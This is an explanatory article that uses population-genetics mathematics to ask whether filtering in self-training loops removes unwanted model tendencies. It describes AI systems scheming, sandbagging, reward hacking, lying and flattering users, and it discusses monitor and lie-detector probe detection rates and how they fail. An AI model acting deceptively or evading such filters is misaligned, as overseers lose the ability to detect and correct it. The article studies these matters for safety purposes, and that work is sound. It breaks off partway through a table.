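# Selection and Drift in Self-Training: When Filtering Removes an Unwanted Model Tendency

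## How self-training rounds resemble generations

Self-training is a way to improve a machine-learning model using data that the model itself produces. The model generates outputs, a filter keeps some of them, and developers train the next model on those, then repeat the cycle with the new model. Because each model learns largely from its predecessor's behaviour, it can inherit habits as well as skills, possibly including unwanted habits. Population genetics, the branch of biology that studies how inherited variants become common or rare, has described this kind of inheritance mathematically since about 1930, and much of that mathematics also applies to self-training.

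### One round, step by step

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, defines the process as a cycle in which a model keeps generating new data to fine-tune itself. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already exists.) A single self-training round has three steps:

1. Generate. Developers give the current model a set of tasks and record its outputs, which might be short answers, chains of reasoning or long sequences of mouse clicks. Often they sample several attempts at each task.
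2. Filter. A check accepts or rejects each output. The check can be a program that tests whether the answer is right, another model acting as judge, or a person.
3. Retrain. Developers train the next model on the accepted outputs, which makes outputs of that sort more probable.

The main reason for working this way is a shortage of data. People have written a great deal of text for models to imitate, but few have recorded themselves working through a long computer task and explaining each step. When ByteDance Seed (2025), in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, built an agent that operates ordinary software by mouse and keyboard, the public recordings soon ran out, and many showed actions without the reasoning behind them. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, add that a fixed dataset brings diminishing returns because it contains none of the feedback an agent gets from trying something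 and failing. Their system writes each task together with a small program that checks the final state of the computer, so the filter doesn't need a human to judge each attempt.

Cost is another reason. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, reports that reinforcement learning (adjusting a model by trial and reward) was an expensive way to produce good reasoning in bulk. The developers drew four attempts per question from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, required a correct final answer, and used the surviving attempts to retrain from a clean checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the model.

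ByteDance's pipeline is an example of a repeated self-training loop. In each cycle, the latest model produces new trajectories, which are step-by-step records of individual attempts, and a validation function scores each one 1 or 0. Trajectories that score 1 join the dataset for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good examples, and the rest go to continual pre-training, an earlier stage meant to build broad knowledge. The developers then retrain the model through pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order, and the retrained model generates the next batch. They report that the share of outputs passing the check rises with each cycle. Human annotators also contribute, so the model's own outputs are not the only source of data.

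In this design, rejected trajectories still reach the next model through pre-training, so part of an unwanted habit that the filter caught could come back. The effect may be slight, because agent data make up only a small fraction of pre-training.

Developers also differ in what they carry over between rounds. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), another computer-use agent, the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab start every fine-tuning run from the same checkpoint, so gains from one iteration reach the next only through the data. Much of that data comes from teacher models and people, so the method is related to self-training but not a pure case of it. *EVO-WAM* (2026), a project on models that connect video with action, instead continues each round from the previous round's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and mixes the new data with everything retained from earlier rounds.

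How an unwanted habit is inherited depends considerably on which weights each round starts from. If a round continues from the previous round's weights, a habit can survive even when none of the kept outputs show it. If every round starts from a common checkpoint, a newly acquired habit can pass to the next model only through the training data, but a habit already in the checkpoint is present at the start of every round.

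### A disposition and the outputs that show it

A disposition is what a model is inclined to do across situations, whether or not it shows in a given output. A filter acts only on outputs, and a model can produce a clean output even if it would have behaved badly on a different prompt. A tendency is an unwanted disposition as it shows in outputs. Its share, written *p*, is the fraction of the model's unfiltered outputs that show it.

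A harmless case shows the gap between the two. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. Anyone who sampled only conversations without this setting would have found very few goblins and might have concluded that the model had no particular tendency to mention them.

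The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI tracked mention rates over training, the rate without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as the rate with it. The share *p* is therefore always specific to the mix of prompts used to measure it, and a low *p* on one mix is weak evidence about the model's underlying disposition.

### Selection, mutation and drift

Suppose some snails in a population have yellow shells and the rest have pink, and young snails inherit their parent's colour. The proportion of yellow snails can change in several ways. Selection reduces it if birds spot yellow shells more easily, so that fewer yellow snails live to reproduce. Mutation increases it if an error in copying a pink parent's genes produces a yellow offspring. Genetic drift reduces it if the pink snails leave more young one year by chance, for reasons unrelated to colour.

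Selection and drift are easy to confuse because both can make a variant rarer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* distinguishes them by process, since their outcomes can be identical. In selection, sampling is discriminate, meaning that the physical difference between the variants is a cause of their different success, while in drift, sampling is indiscriminate and that difference is causally irrelevant. Similarly, if an unwanted tendency in a model becomes rarer over a few rounds of self-training, the filter may have caused the decline, or it may have happened by chance in the sampling.

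The usual picture of drift is a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large draw will have nearly the same proportions of colours as the urn, but a small one may differ considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this picture leaves out reproduction. The Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, adds it. After each draw, the person empties the urn, refills it with balls in the proportions just drawn, and draws again. Each generation is therefore based only on a random sample of the previous one.

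Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 2 of them yellow, and each new generation is made by drawing 100 times from the previous one, returning each ball before the next draw. On average the new generation has two yellow balls, but about 13% of the time it has none, and yellow is then gone for good because no yellow ball remains to copy. More often a few yellow balls remain, and yellow could still be lost in the next draw. If nothing intervenes, every finite population ends up all one colour. A variant's complete takeover is called fixation, and its disappearance is called loss.

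*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this picture to language models, with words in place of gene variants. A model estimates word frequencies from a body of text and generates new text, and the next model estimates its frequencies from that new text. Because the generated text is a finite sample, rare words can be lost, just as yellow balls can.

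*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes an idealised learner for which the correspondence is exact. It represents what a model knows as a list of items, each with a probability, where an item may be a fact, a capability or a mode of behaviour. Producing the next generation means drawing *n* samples from the parent's list and setting the child's probabilities to the frequencies in that sample, which is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. Real networks copy less faithfully, with a bias that Gilestro measured.

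The basic model includes drift but not selection or mutation. A filter adds selection by changing the odds that a given output enters the sample, and imperfect retraining adds mutation by changing some of what the sample would otherwise pass on. Selection doesn't necessarily favour good behaviour, and in the goblin case it favoured the unwanted tendency. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with creature words above outputs to the same problem without them. Many outputs with those words then appeared in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

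### What corresponds to what

| Population genetics | Self-training |
|---|---|
| Generation | One self-training round |
| Variant | The tendency, which an output either shows or does not |
| Frequency of the variant | The tendency's share, *p* |
| Population | The outputs kept for training |
| Fitness | An output's chance of passing the filter |
| Mutation | Reintroduction: retraining turns some clean behaviour into unwanted behaviour |
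| Drift | Random change in *p*, because each model learns from a finite sample |

The population row is the most likely to mislead. In the Wright–Fisher picture of self-training, the population is the set of samples that the next model is trained on, as Gilestro states explicitly for his own version. Each individual is a single output, not an AI system. There is only one model at a time, and it is closer to the urn because it holds the proportions from which the next sample comes.

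The Wright–Fisher model fits real training sets imperfectly because it replaces the whole population each generation. When developers pool data from several rounds, as in *EVO-WAM*, examples from earlier rounds stay in the training set alongside the new ones.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models competition among whole AI systems. The individuals in his theory are complete programs that design their own successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. Because a successor may have little in common with its parent, Harris replaces small random mutations with a one-way walk along a branching tree of possible programs. He sees no reason to expect the process to reach a steady state. In filtered self-training, by contrast, the successor usually resembles its parent, models do not compete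 with each other, and the process may reach a steady state.

A tendency can last without benefiting the model or anything else, which people miss when they confuse these two pictures. It can persist because outputs that show it pass the filter about as often as outputs that don't, or because retraining keeps producing it.

### Two per cent of ten thousand

Suppose a developer keeps *N* = 10,000 outputs in every round, and at the start 2% of the model's unfiltered outputs show some unwanted tendency, so *p* = 0.02. If the filter's choices don't depend on the tendency, about 200 outputs in the first training set will show it, and a next model that reproduces that set faithfully will again show the tendency in about 2% of its outputs. If the filter removes some of those 200, the next model starts with a lower share.

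Some projects keep far fewer than 10,000 outputs. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of language agents that run continuously, kept 221 of 1,320 episodes in its first round and 291 of a pooled 2,640 in its second. At the first round's pass rate of about one in six, a developer would have to generate about 60,000 outputs to keep 10,000. If 2% of the examples in a training set of 221 showed the tendency, there would be only four or five of them, few enough for chance to matter a great deal.

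Over many rounds, the 2% could fall towards zero, settle above zero, or rise. The filter lowers the share by an amount that depends on how well it distinguishes unwanted outputs from clean ones, as measured by the selection coefficient, *s*. Reintroduction raises the share, and drift can move it in either direction.

Researchers who write about these loops mostly worry that unwanted tendencies will grow. According to *Deep Research*, errors that reinforce themselves may accumulate over the iterations and degrade the data. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another survey, warns that a weak signal for critique or revision may only reinforce superficial patterns. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, argue that a model trained mainly on its own data may strengthen its existing biases while improving less and less. They offer this more as a reason for building a system that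 brings in outside material from instructional videos than as a measured result. None of these warnings specifies how fast a share of 2% would grow, or which filters would make it shrink instead.

Whether filtering removes an unwanted tendency matters most for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its trainers. Suppose an early model has a weak tendency to scheme, conceals it poorly, and shows it in 2% of outputs. Filtering might remove the tendency while it is still visible. Or the tendency might pass from round to round until a model is capable enough to hide it, leaving very little for the filter to detect.

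Harris proves that evolution selects whole systems for deception as well as capability if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what its real capability earns. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. The proof relies on assumptions about bounded fitness and about each system's chance of copying itself, and it concerns a population of systems, so it doesn't directly apply to training samples. But a similar worry arises for samples, because misleading outputs that can fool the judge have a better chance of entering the training set.

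The goblin habit gives some sense of how long even an obvious tendency can last. A simple word count was enough to detect it, and OpenAI had noticed and measured it by November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause. A hidden aim would be harder to detect because it has no particular word to count.

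## How a filter's hits and false alarms set the strength of selection

Two probabilities describe how a filter performs in a self-training round. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that the filter rejects an output that shows the unwanted tendency. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that it rejects an output that doesn't. Every rejection of an output without the tendency counts towards *f*, even if the filter rejected it because the answer was wrong.

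### From error rates to a selection coefficient

Suppose the model generates *M* outputs, of which *pM* show the tendency. The filter passes a fraction 1 − *d* of those, which leaves *p*(1 − *d*)*M*. Of the (1 − *p*)*M* clean outputs, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*M* pass. The tendency's share among the kept outputs is therefore

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If the next model reproduces the proportions of its training set exactly, *p*′ is also the share it starts with.

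The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the number of unwanted outputs per clean one. A share of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Dividing the kept unwanted outputs by the kept clean ones gives

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)

Each round thus multiplies the odds by the same number, *w* = (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is the pass rate of unwanted outputs relative to that of clean ones. Geneticists call this relative fitness. The selection coefficient is the shortfall from 1:

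*s* = 1 − *w* = (*d* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

After *t* rounds, the odds are *wᵗ* times their starting value. While the tendency is rare, its share falls by a fraction of about *s* each round.

A filter that rejects outputs at random has *d* = *f*, so *s* is zero however many outputs it rejects. *Never Stop Thinking* kept about one episode in six. If its check were unrelated to some unwanted tendency, it would have removed about five-sixths of both the unwanted and the clean episodes, making the training set smaller without changing the share of unwanted episodes.

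The strength of selection, *s*, depends on how much the filter passes as well as on the gap between *d* and *f*. A filter with *d* = 7% and *f* = 5% has an *s* of about 0.02. With *d* = 85% and *f* = 83%, the gap is still two points, but *s* is about 0.12 because 15% of unwanted outputs pass, compared with 17% of clean ones. In a pipeline that discards most of its outputs, a slight association between the tendency and failure can therefore cause noticeable selection.

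If a developer applies two filters in turn and the filters' errors are independent, their values of *w* multiply. A correctness check unrelated to the tendency has a *w* of 1, so a developer can work out the effect of a dedicated filter without knowing how hard the tasks were.

### Two filters and a biased judge

The model from earlier shows the tendency in 2% of its outputs. Suppose there is no drift or reintroduction, and a filter detects 30% of unwanted outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones. For every 10,000 outputs, it passes 140 of the 200 unwanted ones and 9,310 of the 9,800 clean ones, so the unwanted share drops to about 1.5% in one round. Here *s* is about 0.26. Although the filter misses 70% of unwanted outputs each round, the share falls to about 0.1% after ten rounds.

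Another filter also rejects 5% of clean outputs but only 6% of unwanted ones, so it passes 188 of the 200 unwanted outputs. Its *s* is about 0.01. After ten rounds the unwanted share has fallen only to 1.8%, and reaching 0.1% would take about 285 rounds.

| Round | *d* = 30%, *f* = 5% | *d* = 6%, *f* = 5% | *d* = 5%, *f* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.48% | 1.98% | 2.70% |
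| 5 | 0.44% | 1.90% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.80% | 30.2% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 1.62% | 90.2% |

The weak filter is probably more realistic for an ordinary self-training pipeline. A program that checks whether the final answer is right will reject outputs containing flattery or concealment more often than clean ones only if their answers also tend to be wrong more often.

The last column shows a judge that favours the tendency. Its hit and false-alarm rates are those of the strong filter, swapped, so *s* is about −0.36 and the tendency's share grows from 2% to 30% in ten rounds. The reward signal that favoured goblins also selected in this direction.

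Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a more serious case. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, they prove that the change in its share is

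*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights that training gives to answers with and without the trait, and *Z* is the average weight overall. A pass-or-fail filter gives weight 1 to what it keeps and 0 to the rest, so *m*₁ becomes 1 − *d* and *m*₀ becomes 1 − *f*, and the formula turns into the selection equation above.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the raters who compare answers. If raters favour answers that affirm a user's view, the reward model learns to favour agreement too. Such gaps in reward were common in their experiments, and sycophancy shifted in every configuration they considered. Their analysis also covers best-of-*N* selection, in which a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several candidates. An output's chance of being kept therefore depends on its competitors as well as on its own score.

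### A threshold for classifiers

The ratio *w* appeared in machine learning before anyone applied it to unwanted tendencies. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied when a model can safely learn from machine-generated data. In their theoretical set-up, each data point belongs to one of two classes, and each class forms a cloud around its own centre. A generator labels the points and gets a fraction *p* wrong. A verifier then keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each incorrectly labelled one with probability ψ, and a linear classifier trains on the examples that remain.

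With unlimited data the outcome is all or nothing. The classifier matches the best possible one if *p* is below

*p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gives the opposite answer every time if *p* is above it. Without any verification ψ/φ is 1, and the classifier tolerates error rates up to one half. With a perfect verifier ψ is 0, and the classifier tolerates any error rate short of 100%.

ψ is the chance of keeping a bad example and φ the chance of keeping a good one, so ψ/φ = (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) = *w*. The proof depends on whether fewer bad examples than good ones survive, that is, whether *p*ψ < (1 − *p*)φ. Rearranging gives *p* < *p*\*, where the threshold *p*\* is the starting share at which *p*′ equals one half.

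The jump comes from the kind of learner. A classifier gives one answer for each point, and if its training labels for that region are 51% right and 49% wrong, it learns to give the right answer every time. Tip the balance to 49% right and it always gives the wrong one. A language model that samples its outputs in proportion to learned probabilities would show the fault 49% of the time in the former case and 51% in the latter. (Greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its likeliest next word, brings it closer to the classifier.)

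The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about a tendency at 2%. Even the judge that favours the tendency has a threshold of about 42%, far above 2%. A classifier trained on that judge's selections would still be perfect, but a model that copies the frequencies in those selections would get worse every round.

Feng and colleagues also tested generative models. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task with checkable answers. They then trained new transformers from scratch on its output. Without verification, even 10 million generated examples produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. They also tried verifiers that kept every correct solution but let through a set fraction of incorrect ones, and accuracy rose consistently as that fraction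 fell.

The new model overtook its generator at a *p*\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts about 54% of incorrect solutions, or an *s* of about 0.46. They describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory would predict. But their table gives the generator an accuracy of 20.2% at that tolerance, so its error rate was about 80% and the match is loose.

Their other experiment used Llama-2, a language model from Meta, fine-tuned to summarise news. They selected summaries for retraining by word overlap with a human-written summary, by how probable Llama-2 found each summary, or by how probable the newer Llama-3 found it. Overlap with the human summaries worked best. Selection by Llama-2 also improved on the original generator, while selection by Llama-3 did about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. The measured *p*\*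 values matched this order. A more capable model doesn't necessarily exert stronger selection when used as a filter, and developers can check this beforehand by measuring *d* and *f*.

### The same sign rule in reinforcement learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar rule for reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker, and they explicitly describe the process as natural selection. Their rule depends on Youden's index, *J*, the chance that the checker rewards a correct output minus the chance that it rewards an incorrect one. If the "incorrect" outputs are those that show the unwanted tendency, *J* equals *d* − *f*, the numerator of *s*. Incorrect outputs die out when *J* is positive and take over when it is negative; when it is zero, selection favors neither kind. The researchers observed this change of direction at *J* = 0 when they added artificial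 noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning Python.

Retraining on filtered outputs multiplies the odds of a tendency by a constant each round, so each halving of a rare tendency takes the same number of rounds. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derive for their form of reinforcement learning, however, updates weaken as bad outputs become rare. If the checker sometimes rejects correct outputs, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before. A rare tendency could therefore last much longer under their method than *s* alone would suggest.

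*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the prediction on naturally occurring flaws. The test suites for its coding tasks accepted some wrong programs, but on average they still accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, so *J* was positive. As the theory predicts, wrong programs didn't become more common in any of the three model families. The leaks were concentrated in a few suites, and repairing the worst 18 of the 250 would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

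### What measured filters achieve

Calculating *s* from published results requires both *d* and *f*, but many papers report only how often a judge agrees with people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o as a judge of sycophancy matched the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. *FIGS* (2026) reports exact agreement of 72% and 78% for two newer judges on a four-point scale. Even high agreement isn't enough to calculate *s*. If 2% of outputs are sycophantic, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time and has an *s* of zero.

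*PersistBench* (2026) gives enough detail to do the conversion. Checked against 50 human labels, its sycophancy judge had a precision of 83.33% (the proportion of flagged answers that were sycophantic), a recall of 80.65% (the proportion of sycophantic answers it flagged) and an accuracy of 78%. These figures imply that it flagged 25 of 31 sycophantic answers and 5 of 19 acceptable ones, so *d* is about 81%, *f* about 26% and *s* about 0.74. Fifty labels is a small sample, and two more misses would have lowered *s* to about 0.65.

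A filter's hits and false alarms also depend on how the developer combines judges. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges disagreed on 530 answers from AI tutors, and human reviewers decided that 520 of these were sycophantic. A filter that rejected an answer only if both judges flagged it would have let all 520 through. A filter that rejected an answer if either judge flagged it would have caught all 520, with 10 false alarms. It would still have missed some sycophantic answers, because reviewers who checked 100 cases on which the judges agreed found 10 that both judges had passed.

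Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as the tendency. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that one judge labelled 6.67% of a set of responses sycophantic and another labelled 35.30% of the same set. They seem to have disagreed about hedged answers that neither endorsed nor refuted a false premise. The harsher judge also made plain mistakes. When a model mentioned the misconception that camels store water in their humps and then corrected it, this judge marked the answer as both correct and sycophantic. A filter that relied on this judge would remove some of the answers a developer most wants to keep.

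For reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to give 2% false alarms. On one coding benchmark, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, monitoring without access to the models' reasoning, caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI) and 61% of those by models trained to have a particular character. These rates give *s* values of about 0.86 and 0.60. On another benchmark, a similar gap mostly disappeared when the comparison was limited to tasks that every model had hacked. The detection rate depends on both the filter and the tasks, so a developer who changes the tasks has to measure it again.

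The numbers vary most for deception. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined what they call the Apollo probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier work had credited it with catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. This reduces *s* from 0.96 to 0.73, which means almost seven times as many lies would get through each round.

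They then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate underperformance at maths. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of *d* and 1 − *f*. Doubling this score and subtracting 1 gives *d* − *f*, and a positive *s* is at least that large.

A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, so *s* was at least 0.64. The researchers had chosen training examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which made this judge's task easier. A probe trained on answers to the question "did you lie?" scored 0.65, and the Apollo probe scored 0.52. A classifier based on answers to unrelated questions scored 0.50, no better than chance.

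*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) caught 89% of cases when the test data mixed outputs from different models, but 2% when all outputs came from the same model, because the probes had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. In a self-training round every output comes from one model, so the 2% figure is the relevant one. Since *s* can never exceed *d*, *s* was at most about 0.02. A method that checks consistency across contexts caught 67% at a 5% false alarm rate, which gives an *s* of about 0.65.

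| Filter and what it was tested on | *d* | *f* | *s* | 2% after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, hacks by gpt-oss-20b (*It's Just a Small Weapon*) | 86% | 2% | 0.86 | 0.3% |
| Sycophancy judge (*PersistBench*) | 81% | 26% | 0.74 | 0.5% |
| Apollo probe, prompted lies (Cooney and colleagues) | 73% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| Consistency check, sandbagging (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*) | 67% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.7% |
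| Haiku 4.5, hacks by character-trained models (*It's Just a Small Weapon*) | 61% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.8% |
| "Did you lie?" probe, trained liars (Cooney and colleagues) | not given | not given | at least 0.30 | at most 1.4% |
| Apollo probe, trained liars (Cooney and colleagues) | not given | not given | at least 0.04 | at most 1.9% |
| Sandbagging probes, single model (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*) | 2% | not given | at most 0.02 | at least 1.96% |

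A tendency that appears in 2% of outputs would fall below one output in 10,000 after six rounds if *s* stayed at 0.6, but would take about 130 rounds if *s* stayed at 0.04.

Training a detector on examples of the tendency mainly helps it catch the types it was trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. AUROC was 0.95 for types of lie in the training data and 0.70–0.75 for others. If we assume that the scores for lies and for truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at 5% false alarms *s* is about 0.74 for familiar types of lie and between about 0.14 and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones.

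A developer can recover some of that loss by making the filter stricter. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 and a threshold that discards half of all clean outputs catches about 83% of the lies, and *s* rises from 0.2 to about 0.66. Discarding that many clean outputs would be intolerable in a product that people use, but in self-training it mostly means generating twice as many outputs. A stricter filter only helps if the scores carry some information about which outputs are lies, and only while the model doesn't learn to produce lies that score well.

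That last condition matters in practice. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simulated monitors that made random errors and were 90% and 70% accurate (an *s* of about 0.89 and 0.57) suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors that were initially at least as accurate. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) likewise found that training with a lie detector reduces deception only under certain conditions, including a high detection rate.

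False-alarm rates can also mislead if the clean outputs in the test are too easy to recognize as clean. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs that a nudge in the prompt had influenced it. Some clean outputs came from prompts without a nudge. In others, the model had received an explicit instruction, described it in its reasoning and then declined to follow it, and the monitor counted the description as influence. A self-training filter with this fault would discard examples of the model resisting such instructions.

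An average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose a filter catches 60% of unwanted outputs on half of the prompts and none on the other half, with 5% false alarms throughout. Its average *d* is 30%, the same as for the strong filter in the worked example, which reduced the unwanted share from 2% to 0.1% in ten rounds. If the model learns its behaviour on each half separately, the tendency nearly disappears from the first half. On the second half, the filter removes only clean outputs, so the unwanted share rises to 3.3%. The overall share after ten rounds is still about 1.6%.

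## How sampling noise lets a tendency persist, spread or vanish

The calculations so far assumed that every training set contained exactly the expected number of unwanted outputs, which is seldom true in practice. If a model shows a tendency in 2% of its outputs and a developer keeps 10,000 outputs, the training set might contain 187 or 215 unwanted ones instead of 200. The next model learns from the actual number, and the following round starts from that model's share. Without selection or reintroduction, nothing returns the share to 2%, so the sampling errors accumulate.

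### The noise in a single round

Suppose the filter's choices have nothing to do with the tendency, so *s* is zero, and the developer keeps *N* outputs that the model generated independently. Each one shows the tendency with probability *p*. The number of unwanted outputs then behaves like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin, with mean *Np* and variance *Np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *N* gives the share, which has mean *p* and variance

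*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

The square root of this variance is the typical size of the error. For a share of 2%, this error is about 0.14 percentage points when *N* is 10,000 and 1.4 points when *N* is 100. If the filter selects against the tendency, the same formula applies with *p*′, the share after filtering, in place of *p*.

The probability that all *N* outputs in the training set are clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a rare tendency this is close to e^(−*Np*), so it depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of unwanted outputs. At a rate of 2%, the probability is about 13% with 100 outputs, as in the urn with two yellow balls. It would be about 1% with the 221 episodes that *Never Stop Thinking* kept in its first round, and practically zero with 10,000 outputs. If all the outputs are clean, the next model lacks the tendency unless it inherits it through its starting weights.

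### How diversity decays

Geneticists often measure variation by the chance that two randomly drawn individuals differ. Here that is the chance that one output shows the tendency and another doesn't, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). Sampling leaves the average share unchanged but adds variance, and the variance comes straight out of this quantity. After one round, the expected value of *p*(1 − *p*) is

*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*N*)

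Each round of sampling *N* outputs removes, on average, 1/*N* of the remaining diversity. Half of the diversity is gone after about 0.69*N* rounds, which is 69 rounds for 100 outputs and almost 7,000 for 10,000.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove the same result for a simple language model that predicts the next word from a fixed context. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the model eventually produces the same word every time. They regard training only on generated text as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Mixing in original data at every generation can prevent the collapse if the generated sample is small enough relative to the original data. In a self-training pipeline, the original data would also keep reintroducing any tendency they contain.

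Their bounds put the average time to collapse between the order of *n* and the order of *n*² generations, where *n* is the sample size, and their simulations suggest it is closer to *n*. Population genetics gives a more exact figure for a tendency that an output either shows or lacks. The geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta calculated how long drift takes on average to either remove a variant or spread it to the whole population, and *Structural Drift* applies their result to chains of learners. A tendency that starts in 2% of outputs takes an average of about 20 rounds to vanish or spread to every output with 100 outputs per round, and nearly 2,000 rounds with 10,000.

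### Why a rare tendency usually vanishes

Drift has no direction, so the expected value of the share stays at its starting value, *p*, in every round. The share must eventually reach either 0 or 1, and it then stays there. If it reaches 1 with probability *u*, its final expected value is *u*, so *u* must equal *p*. The chance of fixation for a tendency that the filter ignores is therefore its starting share. Seddik and colleagues prove that, likewise, the probability that the model ends up producing only a given word equals that word's starting probability.

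A tendency present in 2% of outputs thus has a 98% chance of vanishing even if nobody selects against it. With 100 outputs per round, it vanishes after about 16 rounds on average in the runs that lose it, and takes almost 200 rounds to take over in the few where it does. In a short project, the tendency would often vanish and hardly ever take over completely, although its share could still rise a long way.

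When a model has many rare tendencies, drift will probably spread some of them. If 1,000 habits each appear in 2% of outputs and only drift acts on them, about 20 will eventually spread to all outputs, and nobody can predict which. Developers also can't rely on small samples to remove unwanted tendencies, because drift removes rare useful behaviour just as readily.

### Kimura's formula for a disfavoured tendency

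A filter that works changes these odds, and Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, showed by how much. Let *u*(*p*) be the chance that a variant with share *p* eventually reaches fixation. One more round moves the share slightly up or down. If we average the chance of fixation over all the places where the share might land, the average must equal *u*(*p*), since letting a round pass adds no information about how things end. For small changes this requirement becomes

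*M* × *u*′(*p*) + (*V*/2) × *u*″(*p*) = 0

where *M* is the average change in the share per round, *V* is the variance of that change, and *u*′ and *u*″ are the first and second derivatives of *u*.

When *s* is small, a filter lowers the share by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per round, so *M* = −*sp*(1 − *p*). Sampling gives *V* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) cancels and leaves *u*″ = 2*Ns* × *u*′, which means that the slope of *u* grows exponentially with *p*. Since *u* must be 0 when the share is 0 and 1 when the share is 1, the solution is

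*u*(*p*) = (e^(2*Nsp*) − 1)/(e^(2*Ns*) − 1)

This version of the formula is for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. An output resembles them because it either shows the tendency or doesn't. Kimura's worked example is for diploids, which carry two copies, so it has a 4 where the haploid formula has a 2. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives a general form with a constant for the number of copies. Setting that constant to 1 and reversing the sign of *s*, which measures an advantage in that paper, produces the formula above.

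The weak filter from the earlier example rejected 6% of unwanted outputs and 5% of clean ones, so its *s* is about 0.0105. The last column below shows the chances the formula gives for a tendency that starts at 2%. The error and absence columns show the effect of sampling alone in one round.

| Outputs kept, *N* | Typical error in one round | Chance that the training set has no unwanted outputs | *Ns* | Chance of eventual takeover |
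|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 points | 82% | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 13% | 1.05 | 0.6% |
| 221 | 0.9 points | 1.2% | 2.3 | 0.09% |
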